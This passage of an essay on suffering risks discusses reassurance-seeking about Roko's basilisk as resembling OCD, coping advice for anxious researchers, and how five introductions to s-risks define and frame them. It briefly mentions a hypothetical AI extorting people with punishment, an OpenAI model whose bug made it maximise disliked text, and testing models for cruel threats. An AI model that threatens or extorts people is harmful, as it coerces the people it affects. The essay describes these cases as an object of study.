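To study working conditions, researchers would need to compare s-risk staff with people who have equally insecure jobs on less frightening subjects. This is difficult because the field is small. Even a study of 50 s-risk researchers and 50 people in comparable jobs would probably miss any difference in depression rates smaller than, say, 56% versus 29%. It might be more practical to interview the same people every year and see what happens when they change jobs but continue to think about s-risks.

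### Why reassurance can keep a fear going

The exchanges on LessWrong resemble a pattern clinicians see in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), although nobody can diagnose a stranger from a forum post. People with OCD have recurring, distressing thoughts, called obsessions, and try to relieve the distress with compulsions, such as washing or checking. In scrupulosity, the obsessions are about sin or wrongdoing. The psychologist Jedidiah Siev explains that scrupulosity can also be secular, as when someone obsesses over whether failing to recycle a sheet of paper makes them a bad person.

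*Behavioral Features in the Development and Maintenance of Scrupulosity* describes how compulsions sustain the problem, and lists seeking reassurance as a particularly tempting one. Applied to a fear of acausal extortion, the cycle would go like this:

1. The person thinks of a way in which a future AI might punish them, and becomes anxious.
2. They ask someone why it won't happen, and the answer makes them feel better.
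3. The relief wears off. Because asking worked last time, they ask again.
4. They ask more often and get less relief from each answer. Every discussion also reminds them of the fear.

McLean Hospital's *Understanding OCD and Religious Scrupulosity* likewise warns that nothing people do to reassure themselves is ever enough and the symptoms typically don't stop without treatment.

Greenberg describes a friend who flies often but remains terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather constantly before each trip and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe when the weather is perfect and he has checked. Similarly, someone who asks for a refutation of every version of the basilisk may learn only that the versions refuted so far are safe. There will always be another version, because people can imagine a superintelligence with any motive.

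LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk was harmful partly because it hid the counterarguments from worried readers, but endlessly supplying new counterarguments can be harmful too. A sensible compromise is to publish one clear explanation and refer people to it, without debating every variation. Most people who feel uneasy about the basilisk do not have a compulsion, and a good explanation may be all they need. If someone comes back the next day with a slightly different scenario, a better argument probably won't help, and a friend can gently say so and suggest talking to a professional.

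The usual psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention, in which the patient faces the feared thought and practises resisting the compulsion. Good evidence from randomized trials shows that it works for OCD in general, though apparently nobody has tested it on fears about AI. Someone who reads about the basilisk all night is usually looking for reassurance, which is the compulsion, so the reading does not amount to exposure and response prevention.

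The advice has to be different when the danger is real. In a comment on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, its author distinguishes a compulsive fixation from a reasonable response to something frightening. The author thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and that the right response is to take this in, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems best. Fear of s-risks can be reasonable, compulsive, or both. Many s-risks, unlike the basilisk, don't depend on a mistaken argument, but a particular reader's fear of being tortured forever may still be an obsession.

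### What people recommend for staying well

Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for somebody who has studied a global risk carefully and concluded that it is serious. A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety gives a disguised example of a woman whose therapist treated her fear of AI as irrational. This made her more anxious because she felt that even her therapist didn't understand her. A therapist can help a patient without agreeing with them about AI, but probably shouldn't make the treatment depend on winning an argument about it.

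Greenberg prefers to ask how useful the fear is. He asks people to imagine a dial that controls how afraid they feel. Most would keep some fear because it motivates them, but few would leave the dial at maximum. Fear prepares the body for a short burst of action, and nobody can usefully keep that up for years. Rodriguez, who had been inclined to see intense fear as the proportionate response, found she would turn the dial down most of the way.

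He also recommends choosing a few trusted news sources and ignoring the rest. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, checking the news only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. This advice should be even easier to follow for s-risks, which lie mostly in the distant future, so news would rarely make it urgent to read about them.

Some respondents to his survey said that starting concrete work on a problem had reduced their anxiety. This may help a reader who feels helpless, but Taylor's experience shows that a job can also make things worse. Someone who is already struggling might do better to start with a small project that they are free to discuss.

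Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends or family were especially likely to say these were among the things that helped most. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was no comparison group and people usually seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. An organization that runs peer-led courses of cognitive behavioural therapy for effective altruists reports that the courses may add four to eight productive hours to a participant's week. This is the organization's own figure, and people who sign up are presumably motivated to change.

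In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected advice from dozens of essays about coping with the danger from AI. They warn that discussing the subject can worsen existing mental health conditions, and that what helps one person may harm another. For instance, some of the essays urge readers to turn their fear into determination, which could be the wrong advice for someone who already feels responsible for everything.

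Some of the advice helps people who fear extinction but not people who fear s-risks. One essay in the collection compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse to the roughly 1% lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, and notes that people make plans and have children despite such risks. This won't comfort someone who fears something much worse than death. A better answer for them is that worrying does not make the outcome less likely, so they can put the subject aside for a month without letting anyone down.

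In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding argues that people who want to reduce suffering should invest in their own health and abilities, since they will achieve more over a lifetime if they don't burn out. This argument may appeal to readers who feel guilty about resting, because it gives them a reason to rest that they already accept. But scrupulous readers may start to worry about whether they are resting efficiently enough. They could remember that their own suffering counts too, whether or not it affects their work.

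*Scrupulosity*, a short talk given to effective altruists in 2019, explains that such tendencies are a matter of degree and amount to a disorder only if they cause distress and interfere with a person's life. By that standard, someone whose life is disrupted for a month by thoughts of s-risks has good reason to see a professional, even if all the thoughts are true. In the meantime, friends can help by asking how the person is sleeping and eating and whether they would like company, without returning to what a superintelligence might do.

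## How introductions to suffering risks are worded

Introductions to s-risks have to make an unfamiliar and unpleasant subject sound serious without putting readers off. They use quite different names, examples and definitions, and the definition affects how likely s-risks seem. Research on other dangers suggests that frightening people works best when they also learn about something effective they can do, but most introductions to s-risks include little advice of this kind. Nobody seems to have tested the introductions themselves.

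### Five introductions compared

The oldest of the five is *S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a talk that Max Daniel (2017), then at FRI, gave to effective altruists in Boston. He began with an episode of *Black Mirror*. In it, Greta, a digital copy of a human mind, refuses to run her owner's smart home. Matt, whose job is to make such copies obey, speeds up time for her, so that she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

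Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is a 105-page book. Rozas (2023) summarizes its definition of suffering risks and its estimate of their likelihood in *Review of the book*. DiGiovanni's guide is a long survey of the research, and the 80,000 Hours profile is a short page for people choosing a career. The last introduction is the "About us" page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR).

| Introduction | What it covers | Examples | Likelihood | What readers can do |
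|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's talk | Severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than Earth has ever had | Greta, factory farming, AI programs that suffer | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI | Support some AI safety work, international cooperation or FRI's research |
| Baumann's book | Astronomical total suffering on an unprecedented scale | A sadistic dictator, wild animals, experiments on artificial minds | At least 1 in 1,000 | Moral advocacy, better politics, safer technology |
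| DiGiovanni's guide | Suffering in "cosmically significant amounts" | Slavery, factory farming, simulated worlds | The worst cases are much less likely than extinction | Donate or ask for career advice |
| 80,000 Hours profile | Vastly more suffering than Earth has had so far | Lasting dictatorship, animal testing, gladiator fights | Very low for outcomes worse than extinction | Learn about the field, then do research or recruit others |
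| CLR's page | "Worst-case risks" from advanced AI | None | Not given | Get in touch |

None of the four online texts is very graphic. Daniel's story is the most vivid, but he doesn't describe what the confinement feels like, and he tells the audience that this exact scenario is virtually certain not to happen. The blurb for Baumann's book mentions *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror* but also promises steps towards "a brighter future". In an endorsement, the philosopher David Pearce calls the book "disturbing" and its proposals "sensible". Following the 2019 guidelines' advice against vivid descriptions would hardly change any of these texts.

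In most of the examples, as with factory farming, nobody wants the suffering for its own sake. Matt only wants Greta to obey. This answers the common objection that s-risks are unlikely because almost nobody wants to cause suffering.

Factory farming is a real precedent, but it persuades only readers who think the suffering of chickens matters a lot. Daniel could rely on his audience to think so in Boston, where the conference food was largely vegan. Slavery would be a better example for an audience that doesn't care much about animals. Both precedents show that people tolerate terrible suffering when it is profitable, but they don't show that anyone will ever be able to cause it on a cosmic scale.

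DiGiovanni gives an example that might work better with AI researchers. OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible. The stakes were low, but the incident shows how an AI trained to reduce suffering might end up increasing it. Because it really happened, it is also much harder to dismiss as science fiction than Greta's confinement.

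### How the definition changes the odds

Daniel's page defines s-risks in two ways. The introduction defines them relative to the suffering we should expect in the future, as DiGiovanni does. In the talk, Daniel compares them with all the suffering on Earth so far.

These definitions can classify the same future differently. Suppose our descendants settle a million planets, and each planet has a thousandth of the severe suffering that Earth has had in its whole history. The total is a thousand times Earth's. The definition in the talk would count this future as an s-risk come true, even though each planet is far better than Earth has been. The relative definition might not, if we expected a future of that size to contain about that much suffering anyway.

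80,000 Hours says the likelihood of s-risks depends largely on how they are defined. It thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has had, because there may be many more individuals, but it guesses that the likelihood of outcomes worse than extinction is "very low".

Daniel and DiGiovanni, who wrote for the same organization six years apart, make different comparisons when they discuss likelihood. Daniel compares s-risks in general with extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni compares only the worst s-risks with extinction. Their claims may therefore be compatible even though they seem to conflict, but a newcomer who reads only one of them will get a very different impression from one who reads only the other.

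Rozas finds Baumann's definition too broad because it counts total suffering, however mild. If a vast number of people had wonderful lives apart from a few minutes of slight discomfort, the discomfort could add up to an astronomical amount. Daniel's definition avoids this problem by requiring the suffering to be severe. Rozas also finds Baumann's definition too narrow because it excludes the rise of factory farming, which caused terrible suffering but not an astronomical amount. Rozas would count any possible future that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

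That definition would make s-risks easier to believe in. It would also help with the problem Rozas calls fanaticism. If we judge by expected value, a bad enough outcome takes priority over everything else, however unlikely it is. Most people find this hard to accept, but they could still work on smaller, more likely s-risks. However, the term would then cover much of what animal charities already do, and the field would lose its distinguishing feature.

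Daniel answered the same worry differently, telling his audience that if they remembered one thing about probability, it should be that this is not Pascal's wager. Pascal relied on one ancient religion, whereas the case for s-risks relies on technologies that scientists have independent reasons to expect. This is a good reason not to treat the probability as arbitrary, but it could still be one in ten or one in a million.

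### What each name gains and costs

Daniel's title drew attention to s-risks by linking them to existential risk, which his audience already took seriously. He charted risks by how many individuals they affect and how badly they affect each one. S-risks are the worst existential risks because he defined them as having the largest possible scope and severity.

The title of Max Daniel's 2017 talk, "S-risks: Why they are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them", sounds like a reason to drop everything else and work on s-risks. People who remember only the title will probably think Daniel argued for this, but he rejects it in the talk because priorities also depend on how likely a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

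Some s-risks may not be existential risks. Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Some people would say that humanity had fulfilled its potential in such a universe, so no existential catastrophe had occurred. FRI revised this passage in June 2019, when EAF was already using its guidelines, to acknowledge that many people consider a flourishing future more important than preventing the suffering. The new wording fits the guidelines' advice to mention opposing views, though FRI gave no reason for the revision.

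"Astronomical suffering" is more exact because it names both the harm and the scale, and it doesn't rank the problem against other people's. But most people have never had to think about suffering across galaxies, and the phrase can sound like exaggeration. "S-risk" is shorter, but newcomers can't tell what it means. 80,000 Hours puts the term in quotation marks in its website menu, which it doesn't do for the other five "emerging priorities" listed there.

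Daniel expected some people to find suffering risks too weird to support. He replied that ten years earlier almost everyone had ridiculed or misrepresented concerns about superintelligent AI, but that Bill Gates had since endorsed a book on superintelligent AI. This example shows that a strange idea can become respectable, but not that most do, because we rarely hear about the ones that stayed obscure.

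CLR has moved towards the term "worst-case risks". In a forum profile that lists posts up to February 2024, CLR described its aim as preventing technology from causing "suffering on an unprecedented scale (s-risk)". The goal on its current homepage is to "address worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI", and the page doesn't mention suffering. CLR is more explicit with effective altruists, writing in its December 2025 appeal for donations that it works on worst-case risks "in order to reduce s-risks".

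The new wording suits an organization that wants to work with AI companies, because an engineer can help test whether a model makes cruel threats without having an opinion on the suffering of digital minds in other galaxies. The wording also draws less attention to s-risks, and CLR has said it wants to avoid drawing attention to them.

However, many AI safety researchers would take "worst case" to mean human extinction. Somebody who wants to prevent extreme suffering could read CLR's homepage without realizing that CLR works on this. The wording also leaves out s-risks that don't involve AI, such as people spreading wild animals to other planets. CLR's values aren't in its mission statement, but CLR doesn't conceal them. Its "About us" page explains that its main ethical concern is involuntary suffering and that happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering.

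### Common ground and real disagreement

All of these writers could appeal to the fact that nearly everyone opposes extreme suffering. Daniel told his audience that suffering is undesirable under all plausible value systems, all else being equal. DiGiovanni argues more carefully, from moral uncertainty, that someone unsure which moral view is right might choose to prevent s-risks because most views favour it, even if no view they find plausible makes it the top priority.

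This approach lets more people take part because they don't have to accept suffering-focused ethics. It may also make readers less likely to suspect that the author secretly wants humanity to end. Some of the work, such as promoting international cooperation and reducing political polarization, would be worth doing even if s-risks turned out to be impossible.

The objection is that everything else is rarely equal. Suppose a donor can cut either the probability of an s-risk by 1 in 10,000 or that of extinction by 1 in 1,000, and that a good future becomes more likely by the amount cut. If a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and the s-risk −100, the first option is worth 0.02 and the second 0.1, so the donor should choose the second. If the s-risk is worth −2,000, the first option is worth 0.21 and the donor should choose it instead. Donors who hold these two valuations both hate suffering,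 but they disagree about how much happiness could make up for it.

An introduction that mentions only the shared concern leaves out the assumption the choice depends on. Readers might give money or change careers and learn only later that they disagree with the organization's priorities. A writer can easily describe both the agreement and the disagreement. DiGiovanni does this by explaining that some views, including traditional utilitarianism, can favour increasing the chance of a flourishing future if s-risks are improbable enough. In a shorter text, one sentence would be enough: "Almost everyone wants to prevent this, and we give it more weight than most people do."

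### Whether frightening people works

Writers on s-risks worry that readers will dismiss the subject or take it seriously and despair. Most of the relevant research is on fear appeals, which are messages meant to change people's behavior by describing a threat, usually to their own health.

Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, for a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also assured people that they could do something effective, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

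Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) used stricter criteria, including only experiments that varied the threat and the effectiveness of the response separately and measured behaviour as well as intentions. A stronger threat changed behaviour by 0.31 standard deviations when people had an effective response, and had no reliable effect when they didn't.

The usual explanation is that frightened people consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated or by avoiding the subject.

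S-risk introductions do badly by this standard. A smoker knows to quit, benefits personally from quitting and can tell whether they have done it. DiGiovanni's guide describes the danger carefully and at length, then devotes two sentences to next steps. 80,000 Hours tells people to understand the area well before they attempt anything substantial. That is sensible advice in a field where mistakes could make things worse, but it leaves most readers with nothing to do except read more. Baumann's book does better, with five of its eleven chapters on how to reduce s-risks.

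Nobody knows whether any of these actions will work, so writers can't honestly promise results. But they can suggest something modest that an ordinary person can finish. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organizations that work on existential risk, advises them to find out what their audience is able to do. It gives the example of a vaccination campaign aimed at people who can't afford the vaccine. Similarly, telling everyone to consider a career in s-risk research isn't much use when there are so few such jobs.

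The health results suggest that frightening people without offering a remedy is unlikely to achieve much, and this seems likely to hold for s-risks too. But we can infer little about s-risk introductions from the sizes of the effects, because health messages concern the reader's own body, while s-risks mostly threaten beings who don't exist yet.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, since it is also a long-term problem that no individual can solve. Researchers reported in Resilience that, in their experiment, messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing on social media more than any other strategy. But people who saw these messages were less likely to make an effort for the environment than people who saw a neutral message. The negative messages did not affect belief in climate change or support for climate policies.

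If s-risks are similar, a frightening introduction might spread widely but lead to very little work on them. That would be particularly bad for CLR, given its worry about publicity.

The comparison has limits here too. Most people have an opinion about climate change and have heard gloomy messages about it many times, but few have heard of s-risks, so a first description could change their beliefs more. People also have fewer familiar ways to act on beliefs about s-risks, which could make discouragement worse.

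### Tests of messages about AI

Research on messages about AI is closer to the subject, though its results are mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

The team works for campaigning and policy organizations and wants to build public pressure for regulation. It offers three explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Avoidance of death may matter less for s-risks, which are mainly about the suffering of others. The lack of personal connection should matter more, since readers have no experience of digital minds on other planets. This is a reason to start with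 something familiar, such as solitary confinement or a factory farm.

Existential risk may have had some effect even though it came last. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, published by Neuroscience News, describes an experiment with over 10,000 people. Stories about future catastrophes raised participants' concern, but they remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

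A longer presentation to an interested audience can apparently have a much larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University, where people heard a talk about existential risk from AI and then a conversation between two sides. Their median estimate of the risk, if developers proceed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that it should be a global priority. Those who knew least beforehand changed their minds most, which suggests that a person's first introduction to the subject matters a great deal.

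However, these people chose to attend, and they started with an estimate of 50%. The survey also can't show whether the change lasted or whether anyone acted on it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found a much smaller change. The experts seemed slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

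The studies don't really contradict one another, because they measured different things in different people. A short message about extinction may be a poor way to mobilize the public, but a long talk may still persuade people who are already curious. Hardly anyone reads DiGiovanni's guide by accident, so readers of s-risk introductions are probably more like the Harvard audience, and what persuades them may not persuade newspaper readers.

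### The missing study of s-risk readers

None of these studies used material on s-risks, and no one seems to have published a test of how readers respond to it. Writers have only indirect evidence, such as sales, endorsements and forum votes. DiGiovanni's guide has a score of 129 on the EA Forum, but the people who vote there already know the movement's vocabulary, so the score doesn't measure how many newcomers found the subject absurd and closed the page.

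Researchers could test the wording without much difficulty by writing four versions of one short article. Three would call its subject "the worst existential risks", "astronomical suffering" and "worst-case AI risks" respectively, and the fourth would describe the danger without any special term. About 400 readers for each version, or 1,600 in total, would probably be enough to detect even a small difference between any two.

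Researchers could ask readers whether they took the problem seriously, whether they felt hopeless, and what they thought the author was most worried about. The last question would show whether "worst-case AI risks" makes people think of extinction. Half the readers of each version could also get a paragraph describing something useful they could do. The researchers could check a month later who had done it, since the climate experiment suggests that what people share poorly predicts what they will put effort into.
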